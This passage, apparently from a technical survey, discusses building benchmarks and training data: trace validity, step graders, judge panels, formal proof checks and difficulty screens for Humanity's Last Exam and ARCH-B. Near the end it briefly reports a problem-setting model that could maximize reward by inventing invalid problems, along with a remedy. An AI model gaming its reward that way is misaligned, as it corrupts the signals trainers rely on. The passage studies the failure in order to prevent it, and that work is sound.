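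Experiments on models this small can show that a correct answer can follow an invalid trace, even when the training traces are flawless and the model has no incentive to hide anything. They can also show that the gap between answer accuracy and trace validity widens as problems become longer than those in training. They can't show how often this happens in frontier models, which are far larger and learn from much more varied data. Puduppully and colleagues make the same point and call for direct tests. They also note that an invalid trace doesn't prove that a model did no useful reasoning internally. But a builder who wants to publish worked solutions still needs valid traces.

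There is one fairly direct test, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026). It used 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, excluding multiple-choice questions and questions that needed only recall. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, two language models annotated all of them in a structured debate, and the lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

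Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a reasoning error. Most of these errors did not affect the argument: eight were in explorations that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions (1.3%). One of these counted the eigenvalues below 14 in a physics model. It wrongly claimed that two of them were equal, but both were below 14, so the count was still right.

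The sound share was therefore about 84% on a strict definition and nearly 99% if only failures of the main argument count as errors. The labels are uncertain, since the physicists and the models agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. But the result fits the formula, because these models were often right and the answers were hard to guess.

Older models did much worse on olympiad mathematics. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 455 shortlisted olympiad problems. When the final answer was right, the whole solution was right 12.5% of the time for OpenAI's o1, 14.3% for o3-mini and never for DeepSeek R1. A solver can often find the answer to an olympiad problem by trying small cases, but proving it is much harder, so $g$ is probably large. The rate at which correct answers come with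 sound reasoning varies with the questions and models, so a builder has to measure it on the ones in use.

### Trained step graders

A step check can be a model trained to score each step, usually called a process reward model. Training one requires step labels, and developers often produce them automatically. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains, a model writes $N$ continuations from a given step, and the label is the share that reach the reference answer:

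$$\text{label of a step} = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the key}}{N}$$

This measures whether a step can lead to the key, not whether the step is valid. In attempt 7 of the toy question, the senseless multiplication produces 15. Almost every continuation after that will end in 15, so the step gets a label near 1. If the key were 21, the valid steps in attempt 2 would get labels near 0. A grader trained on such labels can have the same weaknesses as the outcome check it was supposed to improve on.

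Chi and Wang (2026) get labels another way in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*. They start from a verified chain of symbolic reasoning, insert an error at a chosen step and recompute everything after it, so they know exactly where the reasoning first fails. The resulting data helped on logic benchmarks, but the evidence that it helps with mathematics is preliminary.

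*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding public test of step checks. It uses 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Expert annotators labeled 1,860 steps and marked 780 as wrong, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake. The work took over 500 hours, or more than two and a half hours per solution.

The main score is balanced F1. If $a$ is the share of correct steps that a grader passes and $c$ the share of wrong steps that it catches, then

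$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

A grader that passes everything has $c = 0$ and scores zero. The best of the trained step graders scored 60.3% on individual steps, while GPT-5, prompted as a judge, scored 85.8%. Weak judges tended to pass nearly every step. For example, Llama-3.3-70B's scores imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones.

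A grader that does well on an easier benchmark may do poorly on frontier-level problems. On finding the first error, a 72-billion-parameter grader from the Qwen family scored 78.3% on ProcessBench, an older benchmark, but 37.3% on *Hard2Verify*. A newer 4-billion-parameter grader, from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scored 85.2 on ProcessBench after training on only 3,200 traces with outcome labels. That score is impressive for the model's size, but it is little evidence of how well the model would grade olympiad proofs. Trained graders take little enough compute to run on every trace, so they make sense as a first pass on routine problems, but they miss too many errors on frontier-level questions to certify a worked solution.

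### Panels of model judges

A general-purpose model can also act as a judge. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) describe two common ways a judge can miss an error. It may repeat the flawed argument and approve it, or supply a missing justification itself and treat the proof as complete. Smaller models were up to 10 points less accurate than frontier models and much more likely to change their verdict when given the same proof again.

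Inconsistent judges can be useful in a group if they miss different errors. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) have several judges independently examine a trace and list defects, giving a step number, a severity and a quotation as evidence for each. The findings then go through either consolidation, where a single model reviews them all alongside the trace, or deliberation, where the judges argue over them under a moderator that sees the discussion but not the trace.

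The researchers tested the method on *Hard2Verify*.

| Judge | Balanced F1 | Cost for 200 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 73.7% | $79.13 |
| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, consolidation | 80.3% | $6.50 |
| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, deliberation | 82.3% | $12.35 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 83.9% | not reported |
| Five strong models including GPT-5.4, deliberation | 84.4% | not reported |

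Three runs of one cheap open model nearly matched GPT-5.4, although the best single run scored only about 69%. Adding four other models to GPT-5.4 barely helped. Most of the gain came from pooling findings. Combining every defect any judge reported captured much of that gain and beat deliberation in two of six panels. Majority voting did badly because judges rarely flagged exactly the same steps.

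The panel of five strong models still missed about 13% of the wrong steps, and about 22% of the steps it flagged as wrong were actually correct. Deliberation is also slow, since the three gpt-oss judges needed 2,173 model calls for the 200 solutions. That is acceptable for building a benchmark, where nobody needs a verdict within seconds.

Errors are harder to detect in accepted traces than in *Hard2Verify*, because there is no wrong final answer to indicate a mistake. Wang and colleagues ran a panel on 1,536 traces with correct answers to problems from AIME 2026, a high-school competition, and the panel flagged 505 of them (33%). Nobody checked those flags against human labels, so the 33% is not an estimate of $g$.

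### Whether the judge should see the answer key

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether giving eight judge models the answer key helped them assess reasoning traces. Average balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of flawed traces caught and the share of sound traces passed, rose from 64% to 80%. But the judges caught more errors only in traces with wrong answers, where comparing the answer with the key is enough. On the 24 flawed traces with correct answers, the average share caught fell from about 52% to 44%. With so few traces the drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the key helped. The result on these traces is the one that matters for rejection sampling, because every trace that passes an outcome check has a matching answer.

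The formula shows how much such a judge improves a set of accepted traces. If the judge passes a share $a$ of the sound traces and a share $b$ of the unsound ones, the sound share becomes

$$\frac{as}{as+bg}$$

Without the key, the judges passed about 66% of the sound traces on average and 48% of the flawed ones with correct answers. In the five-option example, filtering at those rates would raise the share of sound traces only from 36% to about 43%, and would discard a third of the sound traces. This estimate is rough because bare guesses should be easier to catch than subtle physics errors. Stronger judges would also do better, as Claude Fable 5 passed 96% of the sound traces.

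A wrong answer key can make judges pass errors they would otherwise catch. The researchers took 82 traces with wrong answers and told seven of the judges that each answer was known to be correct. The share of traces flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the judges saw the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they saw no key. In many cases, a judge that had located the exact error without a key passed the same trace when the false key agreed with it. Stronger judges were also affected. Fable 5's flag rate fell from 83% without a key to 19% with the false one. A builder who wants the step check to provide independent evidence should therefore hide the key from the judge.

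### Formal logic and machine-checked proof

A formal check replaces the judge's opinion with a computation. Suppose Alice scored higher than Bob, Charlie scored lower than Alice, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. The conclusion that Diana scored higher than Bob may sound plausible in a trace, but a logic solver can find a counterexample, such as scores of 3 for Alice, 2 for Bob, 1 for Diana and 0 for Charlie.

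In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to produce training data:

1. DeepSeek-R1 writes four traces per problem, and a judge model identifies those with correct answers.
2. Another model splits a correct trace into parts, writes code or logical constraints for each part, and predicts the output.
3. A sandbox runs the code.
4. If the output matches the prediction exactly, the part is accepted.
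5. If it doesn't, a model decides whether the difference matters. The pipeline rewrites the reasoning to fit the real output when the difference is harmless, and otherwise discards the part.

The pipeline began with 84,641 samples. Removing problems that DeepSeek-R1 always or never solved left 19,543, and translation, validation and deduplication reduced these to 14,117. The problems DeepSeek-R1 never solved had no correct trace to translate.

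If the formal translation is correct, a solver reliably catches contradictions and conclusions that don't follow. It can't check whether the translation preserves the original sentence's meaning. Because the same model writes the code and predicts its output, a match between the predicted and actual output shows only that the code behaved as expected. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors are a problem for ambiguous or commonsense material.

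This makes it hard to interpret their finding that formal checking disproved 39.3% of the steps in traces with correct answers and 52.4% in traces with wrong ones. Some of the disproved steps were probably mistranslated, since it would be surprising for so many traces to end correctly if nearly two in five of their steps were false. Using the solver during reinforcement learning roughly doubled training time.

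Full machine-checked proof is the strictest option. In a proof language such as Lean, the problem statement and the whole argument are formal, and a small program checks every inference, so an invalid step can't pass. The formal statement can still differ slightly from the original problem, and a valid proof of the wrong statement also passes. The check also applies only to the formal proof, not to the original trace, and a model may have filled gaps in the trace while translating it.

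The main difficulty with Lean-based checking is translating ordinary-language proofs into formal ones. Naik and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that automatic methods still struggled with the breadth and ambiguity of ordinary-language proofs, though this may soon change because models are improving quickly. Cao and colleagues point out that Lean-based checking also depends on mature libraries of formal definitions and theorems. It therefore works well for much of mathematics but poorly for a chemistry question that rests on experimental facts.

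### Sound traces that fail the check

Stricter checking also discards good traces. In a sample of 9,162 traces, Cao and colleagues found that 3,706 failed the exact comparison between predicted and actual output. Of those, 2,306 differed only in ways that didn't matter, such as capitalization, ordering or numerical precision. A pipeline that used only the exact comparison would have discarded these traces, a quarter of the sample.

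Strict instructions have a similar effect on model judges. Naik and colleagues found that a prompt demanding step-by-step evaluation pushed judges toward rejecting correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27 points. They suggest that such a judge may overlook how a proof's overall structure resolves an apparent problem in one step. With some prompts designed to find errors, judges rejected up to 37% of correct proofs. To address this, they combined 12 judgments, some from general prompts and some from specialized ones, and accepted a proof if at least eight were favorable. On one set of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, from 75.5% to 85.2%.

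Whether to reject a trace sometimes depends on what the builder wants it for. A trace in which the model makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it is good evidence that the model can solve the question, but it needs editing before it can serve as a worked solution. A check that rejects any trace containing a false statement does not distinguish this trace from a lucky guess.

False rejections do the most harm on hard questions. If a model solves a question soundly in only one of 16 attempts, rejecting that trace leaves the builder with no sound solution.

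A wrong answer key makes matters worse. In the formula, a wrong key to a question with one right answer makes $s = 0$. Yeadon and colleagues judged the key wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely. A judge that sees a wrong key may also give false reasons for rejecting good traces. When the researchers showed judges a false key alongside sound solutions, the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and 83% of the new flags were for a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the final answer. A reviewer reading those reports would find specific criticisms of correct steps and little reason to suspect the key.

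## How questions are screened for difficulty

Whether a question passes a difficulty screen depends on the question, but also on how the builder ran the models. Before setting a threshold, the builder has to decide:

- which models to run;
- how many attempts each model gets;
- whether the models can search the web or run code, and how long they can reason;
- who or what grades the answers;
- whether the people writing the questions see the models' answers as they write.

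Any of these choices can change which questions look hard. For example, a model without tools may fail a long calculation that it could do in seconds by running Python.

The effect of the number of models and attempts is easy to calculate. Suppose the builder keeps a question only if no model ever succeeds. If model $i$ has pass rate $p_i$ on the question and gets $k$ independent attempts, then

$$\text{chance that the question survives} = \prod_i (1-p_i)^k$$

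The table shows the result when six models all have the same pass rate.

| Pass rate of each model | One attempt each | Four attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 29% |
| 20% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.6% | under 0.001% |

If no model solves a question, that is much weaker evidence of difficulty after six attempts than after 24. When the models' pass rates differ, a question's chance of surviving the screen depends most on the model that does best on it. If one model solves a question 90% of the time, the question has at most a 10% chance of surviving, however badly the other models do.

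### The screen for Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues ran four models on every question: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. They also ran OpenAI's text-only models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on questions without an image. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

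A rule that every model must fail would have thrown out many multiple-choice questions that none of them could solve, because models sometimes guess correctly. If six models all guess at random on a five-option question, that rule would keep the question only 26% of the time, while the all-but-one rule would keep it 66% of the time. With the four models used for image questions, the figures are 41% and 82%.

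(The main text of the paper gives a slightly different rule for multiple choice, which is that the models must do worse on average than random guessing. The two versions agree for five options and six models, where one success is 17% and guessing gives 20%. They disagree for five options and four models, where one success is 25%.)

The screen also used GPT-4o as its grader, whereas the final benchmark used o3-mini. If GPT-4o wrongly rejected some answers that o3-mini later accepted, this could explain some of the points the screening models scored on the finished exam, though probably not many.

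The organizers did not screen for questions answerable by web search until after the first release. They used search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, along with Perplexity's Sonar models, to find questions that a model got right with search and wrong without it. People then checked these questions and removed the ones whose answers were easy to find online. Frontier models scored about the same before and after the removal, which isn't surprising, since they were answering without search.

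The results of a screen may also depend on how long the models are allowed to reason. The journal version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), groups the answers of several reasoning models by length. Accuracy rises with length up to about 16,000 tokens and then falls. Models probably write their longest answers to the questions that are hardest for them, so the fall doesn't show that reasoning beyond that point hurts. The rise does suggest that a screen with a limit of a few thousand tokens would label some questions as hard that the same models could solve with a higher limit.

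### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The screening system logged over 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers with graduate degrees. In the first round, each question got one to three reviews meant to help its author improve it. About 6,000 candidates remained after this round. Organizers and expert reviewers then chose the final questions in a second round and kept some private to detect models that have memorized the public ones.

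The first public version had 2,700 questions. According to the leaderboard page for the exam of Phan and colleagues, the organizers removed errors that readers had reported, along with the searchable questions, and filled some of the gaps from a backup pool. They fixed the total at 2,500 in April 2025. (They also ran audits of the answer keys.)

About 19% of attempts (13,000 of 70,000) produced a question that was too hard for the models. The share of distinct question ideas that eventually proved too hard could be a good deal higher, because an author could try several versions of one question before finding one that worked.

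Prize money and co-authorship gave question writers reasons to keep trying. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, for a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and those with more accepted questions were listed higher.

The Center for AI Safety organized Humanity's Last Exam with the data company Scale AI. In its call for submissions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, the Center strongly encouraged question writers to have at least five years of experience in a technical job or to be PhD students or above. It had found that undergraduates' questions tended to be too easy for the models. It also told writers to avoid trick questions.

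*Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a contributor's post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, reports that the models were harder to beat than the author had expected from using free chatbots. Often several models got a question wrong but at least one got it right, which was enough to block the question.

The same author and his son also found that they could easily beat every model by asking for the hyperfactorial of $n$ for some fairly small values of $n$. The hyperfactorial of $n$ is $1^1 \times 2^2 \times 3^3 \times \dots \times n^n$, so the hyperfactorial of 4 is 27,648. The reviewers rejected the question as too simple. The exam excluded straightforward calculations and questions that ordinary people could easily answer, even if every model failed them.

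The model screen would have accepted the hyperfactorial question, so the exam's expert level comes from the instructions to authors and from the reviewers, who decided which model failures were interesting enough to count.

After assembling the exam, the organizers chose not to rerun the screening models to remove questions that any of them now solved. They considered those questions a natural part of the dataset. As a result, the four models that had screened every question scored above zero at launch, between 2.7% and 8.0%. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores this close to zero are not strong evidence of progress.

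### Letting through questions that some models solve

Benchmark builders can also set a looser threshold and rely more on human review. Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026) did this in *ARCH-B*, which tests whether models can recognize the same building in different kinds of image. In a typical question, the model sees a floor plan and must choose which of four photographs shows that building.

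One benchmark started with 3.9 million images from real-estate listings and architecture websites. A program generated 2,200 questions, 200 for each of 11 question types, and picked wrong options that looked similar to the right one. Four models then answered every question: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Mistral's Pixtral Large. Questions that at most two models answered correctly went to manual review.

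This rule suits a four-option test. If all four models guess at random, there is a 32% chance that they all miss, but a 95% chance that at most two are right. A rule requiring all four to fail would discard most of the questions that the models can't solve. However, the looser rule also admits many questions that some of the models can solve.

Two researchers reviewed each of the 1,013 questions that passed the screen. They knew how many models had answered correctly, but not which models had done so or which options the models had chosen. They could answer each question themselves before deciding whether to keep it. They rejected questions with duplicate images, images of the wrong type, or no answer that a person could work out.

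| Screening models correct | Sent to review | In the final benchmark | Share kept | Accuracy of other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 147 | 33 | 22% | 28.7% |
| 1 of 4 | 256 | 77 | 30% | 41.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 610 | 244 | 40% | 59.0% |

The last column is good evidence that the screen found real difficulty. Models that took no part in the screening also did worse on the questions that fewer screening models had solved. On the questions that no screening model solved, they did only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing. (These accuracies are a little low across the board, because a few models often failed to give an answer in the required format, and the researchers counted this as wrong.)

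Reviewers kept 40% of the questions that two models had solved, but only 22% of those that no model had solved. Some of this difference may come from balancing the final set, but one would also expect a difference if broken questions are more common among those that every model fails.

However, the questions were easier for the screening models than the screen suggested. The counts in the table imply that the four models gave 565 correct answers to the final 354 questions during screening. When Parikh and García del Castillo y López later evaluated 25 models on the finished benchmark, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Pixtral Large gave about 645 correct answers between them, even without Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1 scored 78% and ranked fourth. Changes in the setup may explain some of the increase, but bad luck in the screen probably explains some of it too, because each model had only one graded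 answer per question.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 83.9%, which leaves limited room for higher scores on the benchmark. Human non-experts scored 35.4%. Across question types, difficulty for people was only weakly related to difficulty for models (a rank correlation of 0.33), so screening questions with models may not select the ones people find difficult.

### Ability minus difficulty

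To compare thresholds more carefully, it helps to have a model of how difficulty works. Item response theory, which comes from research on human testing, places test-takers and questions on the same scale. In the one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, each AI model has an ability $\theta$ and each question has a difficulty $\beta$. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

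$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and falls to 12% when ability is two units below.

The formula also gives the amount that each question contributes to measuring a model's ability. Write $p$ for the chance of success. A question is useful if $p$ changes quickly as ability changes, and less useful if the result of each attempt is noisy. Statisticians combine these into a quantity called Fisher information, which is the squared slope of $p$ divided by the variance of one attempt. In this formula, the slope and the variance both equal $p(1-p)$, so

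$$\text{information per attempt} = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p)$$

The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table shows how precisely 100 questions of equal difficulty would measure a model's ability if the model attempted each question once.

| Ability minus difficulty | Pass rate | Information per question | Standard error from 100 questions |
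|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.105 | 0.31 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 0.75 |
| −6 | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 2.0 |

At a difference of −4, the builder would need about 14 times as many questions as at 0 to get the same precision. The same is true at +4, where the questions are too easy.

If every model fails a question on every attempt, the question can't help rank those models because they all score zero on it. Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 questions and another solves 50. If the builder adds 100 questions that both models fail, the scores become 30% and 25%. The order is the same, but the gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to five without any change in the models.

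The formula can't assign such a question a finite difficulty either. Raising $\beta$ always improves the fit to a record of only failures, so the best estimate is infinite. A screen that keeps only questions with no successes therefore leaves the builder with questions of unknown difficulty. Some could be slightly too hard for the screening models, and others could be impossible.

### Pass-rate windows

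To measure current models, it makes sense to drop questions with very high or very low pass rates and keep those in the middle. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tests several ways of doing this as part of a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, where the "boundary" is the difficulty at which a model succeeds about half the time.

The researchers covered four kinds of behavior: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and resisting pressure to agree with false claims. For each, they generated 500 test prompts and ran each of nine open models 40 times on every prompt, for a total of 180,000 attempts per category, far more than in the screens described above. They then compared 15 filters.

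| Type of filter | Keeps a prompt if | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Average window | the average pass rate of the nine models is within a range | 5 |
| Difficulty window | its estimated difficulty is within or near the range of the models' abilities | 4 |
| At-least-one window | at least one model's own pass rate is within a range | 2 |
| Variance and correlation | pass rates differ enough between models, track their overall scores, or both | 3 |
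| No filter | always | 1 |

Wang and colleagues compared the filters on the precision of the difficulty estimates, the amount of original information retained, the fit of the one-parameter formula, and its accuracy in predicting results held back from the fit. Only the two filters that keep a prompt if at least one model's pass rate falls within a set range were among the best trade-offs between precision and retained information in all four categories. They chose the one with the wider range, 20% to 80%. It kept between 183 and 416 of the 500 prompts, depending on the category, and an average of 93% of the information.

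Average pass rates across models can be misleading. If eight models always pass a prompt and one always fails, the average is 89%, which is inside a window of 5% to 95% even though no model is near its boundary. The at-least-one rule drops such a prompt. The prompt does separate the weak model from the other eight, but its difficulty is hard to estimate, because any value between the weak model's ability and that of the others would fit the results about equally well.

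Very narrow pass-rate windows also did badly. Keeping only prompts with an average pass rate between 40% and 60% left 30 to 64 prompts in three of the categories, where the fitted formula predicted the held-out results worse than assuming a 50% chance every time.

The researchers also devised a two-stage version that uses fewer attempts. Each model first gets 14 attempts at a prompt. If every model either passes all 14 or fails all 14, the prompt is dropped. Otherwise, each model gets the remaining 26 attempts. The worst case is a prompt that one model passes 20% of the time and the others never pass. The chance of wrongly dropping it is $0.8^{14}$, or about 4.4%. The two-stage version saved 15% of the attempts on average, and 33.5% in the instruction-following category, where many prompts had pass rates at one extreme. The saving is fairly modest because the first stage uses over a third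 of the full 40 attempts.

These results are a good guide to measuring models similar to the nine in the study. They are less useful for building a benchmark for models that don't exist yet, because most of the criteria reward information about the models already tested. The problem appeared when the researchers followed up by placing five other models on the scales, all small open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In seven of the 20 combinations of model and category, the new model was outside the range of the original nine, and in six of those seven it was above all of them.

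### Why builders keep questions that every model fails

A question that no current model can solve is useless for comparing current models, but it may become useful later. Under the formula, its information rises as the ability of new models approaches its difficulty. Builders of frontier benchmarks expect this to happen quickly, so they accept a test that separates today's models poorly but will stay useful longer.

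This screening worked for Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions were selected because earlier models failed them. GPT-5 scored 25.3%. By November 2026, the top entry on Phan and colleagues' leaderboard had reached 54.8%, and the second had reached 46.5%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the exam clearly separates these two, although the next four entries are all within about two points of second place.

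The questions also turned out to differ a lot in difficulty. The AIMS lab at Stanford has collected question-by-question results for 19 later systems on 1,792 questions from the exam of Phan and colleagues. Its sample questions include some that none of the tested systems solved, one that 44% solved, one that 78% solved, and one that all solved. Almost no screening model had solved any of these questions, so the original screen gave little indication of how they differed in difficulty. The collection has results for only 39% of the possible pairs of system and question, so some of these percentages are based on few answers. Some answers cite web pages, so access to search probably accounts for part of the spread.

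Keeping all the unsolved questions also keeps those with wrong answer keys. Models may score zero on these indefinitely, even as they improve and start to solve the questions that are merely hard.

Another option is to hold questions in reserve. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam maintain an updated version called HLE-Rolling, and in September 2026 they replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones from their held-out set. This keeps the test useful for the best models, but scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation is designed to avoid that problem by estimating each new prompt's difficulty on the existing scale, which requires running the original nine models on the prompt.

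### Filtering a pool or writing against the models

The *ARCH-B* and Humanity's Last Exam screens also differ in when they use the models. Parikh and García del Castillo y López generated a fixed pool of questions and then used the models to choose among them. Humanity's Last Exam tested questions on the models during writing, so writers could revise a question until the models failed it.

With a fixed pool, the models affect which questions stay but not what they contain. The builder also knows exactly what the screen removed. In *ARCH-B*, 46% of the pool passed the screen and 16% reached the final benchmark. A researcher with access to the pool could try another threshold, swap in different screening models, or read a sample of the discarded questions. (Automatic methods such as AFLite, an algorithm that removes examples that simple classifiers find predictable, also work on a fixed pool.)

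The separation isn't perfect in practice. Many questions in an early round of *ARCH-B* were too easy or impossible to solve, so the researchers changed how the program chose images before generating more questions. But this was a change to the general procedure, and nobody rewrote individual questions in response to a particular model solving them.

When people try to write questions that the models get wrong, the models' answers affect what the questions contain as well as which ones are kept. An author whose question the models answer correctly can look for a weakness elsewhere, as the economist did with hyperfactorials. There is also no fixed pool to compare the kept questions with, because the next question an author writes depends on how the models did on the last one.

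Revising a question also makes it more likely to pass the screen by luck. Suppose six models each have a 20% chance of solving a question. As the first table in this section shows, the question gets through 26% of the time with one attempt per model. If the author submits it three times, its chance of getting through at least once is $1-(1-0.262)^3$, or about 60%. A platform can block exact repeats, but the author can still get another chance by rewording the question without changing its difficulty.

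Some revisions are clearly worthwhile. Phan and colleagues encouraged question writers to change a question, for example by adding answer options, if a model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. This makes a lucky guess less likely and helps keep hard questions that a check of the final answer alone would have rejected. However, it requires the writers to judge the models' reasoning fairly when they have a financial interest in finding it faulty.

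Writing questions against the models also has a big practical advantage over filtering a fixed pool, which can run out of hard questions. If frontier models solve nearly everything in the pool, a large share of the few questions left will be broken. Human authors can respond to stronger models by writing harder questions. In many expert subjects, no program can generate a suitable pool. For a benchmark like Humanity's Last Exam, a fixed pool would have needed thousands of expert-written questions, most of which the builder would have discarded.

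A program can also write against a model, and it doesn't have to aim for failure. When a new model falls outside the range of its scale, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation searches for prompts that the model passes about half the time. It takes a basic request, adds features that tend to make it harder, and measures the model's pass rate $\hat{p}$. The search then favors the kinds of request and feature that score well on

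$$\text{reward} = 1 - 2\,|\hat{p}-0.5|$$

The reward is 1 when the model's pass rate on a prompt is 50%, and 0 when the model always fails or always passes.

Wang and colleagues tested the search on each of their nine models and then ran all nine on the resulting prompts. Stronger models got harder prompts, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 between a model's ability and the average difficulty of the prompts found for it. For most models, the difficulty on the common scale was about right. The biggest exception was a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, in the category of harmful requests. The search had selected prompts that this model passed about half the time, but its predicted pass rate from the common scale was 83%. Those prompts seem to expose weaknesses that the other models mostly didn't share.

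## Finding verified solutions to questions that models fail

When every screening model fails a question, the difficulty screen keeps it, but rejection sampling returns no reasoning traces for it. The grades also don't show whether the question is hard, its wording allows more than one answer, or the answer key is wrong.

Treating failure as proof of difficulty can go badly wrong. In one kind of training, a "setter" model invents problems, a "solver" model attempts them, and the setter earns more reward as the solver's accuracy falls. As Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, the setter can then get the maximum reward by inventing invalid problems. Their remedy is to reward difficulty only after a separate check has accepted the problem and its answer:

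$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1 - \text{solver accuracy} & \text{if the check accepts the pair} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Builders of training data sometimes assume that tasks strong models fail are probably flawed. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that GPT-5-High, the strongest model tested, passed under 20% of the test cases on about 3% of the paper's generated programming tasks, and it treats those tasks as likely to be ambiguous, unsolvable or mislabeled. This is sensible for training, but someone building the hardest possible benchmark would be most interested in these tasks.

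Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to sort failures by likely cause. A model attempts each science question several times, and a final step reviews the question, the answer key and the graded attempts together. Several attempts that agree on a different answer suggest that the key is wrong. A rejected answer that makes sense under another reading suggests that the question is ambiguous, and different grades for equivalent answers suggest that the grader is unreliable. This helps diagnose failures, but questions that seem truly hard still need verified solutions.

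### A stronger solver or more attempts

The simplest fix is to use one model to write the solutions and a weaker one to measure difficulty. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MMFineReason*, a training set of mostly mathematical questions about images. A 235-billion-parameter model wrote traces for 2.3 million questions. The researchers discarded about 20% because the final answer didn't match the key, and other filters brought the total to 1.8 million. A 4-billion-parameter model then attempted each question four times, and the 123,000 it failed every time became the hard subset. Every question in that subset already had an accepted trace from the larger model.

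This verifies that a stronger model can reach the answer in the key, with the usual limits of checking only the final answer. Four straight failures by the smaller model are weak evidence that a question is hard, since a question it solves 53% of the time has a 5% chance of producing them. Such cases are probably uncommon, because pass rates in this dataset cluster near 0 and 1. Training on the hard subset, which is 7% of the data, gave performance close to that of training on the full set.

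In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a second strong model to check the first. Gemini 3 Pro generated 1,500 hard physics problems with reference solutions, and 908 passed a quality review by models. GPT-5 then attempted each of these three times, and the researchers kept the 631 that it solved at least once. Each answer is a Python function that must match the reference function on up to ten sets of inputs, so an accidental match is unlikely for most problems.

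Woodward and colleagues assume that "coincident errors are rare" between the two models. They also argue that losing the other 277 problems does no harm, because any problem too hard for GPT-5 would also be too hard for the 7-billion-parameter model they were training. The builder of a frontier benchmark would want the sound problems among those 277, though others may have had faulty references. In one case, the reference code handled only some of the test inputs, and other frontier models failed because their code was more complete.

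A solver check also can't detect a problem that is too easy. Some of the physics problems came with notes on conventions that gave away much of the method, and validation scores fell from about 60 to 54 after the researchers corrected them.

A builder with no stronger model can sample the same model more times. By the earlier formula, a question with a 1% pass rate will usually survive a four-attempt screen but has a 95% chance of yielding at least one accepted trace within 300 attempts. A single accepted trace after hundreds of failures may have reached the right answer by luck, so its reasoning steps need checking.

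A solver can also have the advantage of extra information. *SLU-2K* (2026), a benchmark for sign language translation, keeps a question only if models find it hard without the original sentence and a model answers it correctly with the sentence. The builders drop questions that the model still gets wrong with the sentence, since these are probably ambiguous or badly written.

### Questions built from a computed answer

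A builder can also start from the answer. In *DRBENCHER*, Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026) generate questions that require both web research and calculation:

1. Choose an entity with numerical data in Wikidata, a public database. One example is the Chilean city of Los Ángeles.
2. Choose a formula, such as population divided by area, and compute the answer with code.
3. Have a model collect at least three facts about the entity, and check them against Wikipedia.
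4. Have the model write a question that describes the entity through those facts without naming it.
5. Recompute the answer, and drop questions that are ambiguous or that reveal the entity or the answer.
6. Run a screening model ten times without tools and ten times with them. Keep the question only if fewer than half of the attempts succeed in each round.

The answer key exists before any model tries the question, so the difficulty filter can keep questions that no model solves. The method verifies the calculation, but the data may still be out of date, and the question's wording may not identify the entity.

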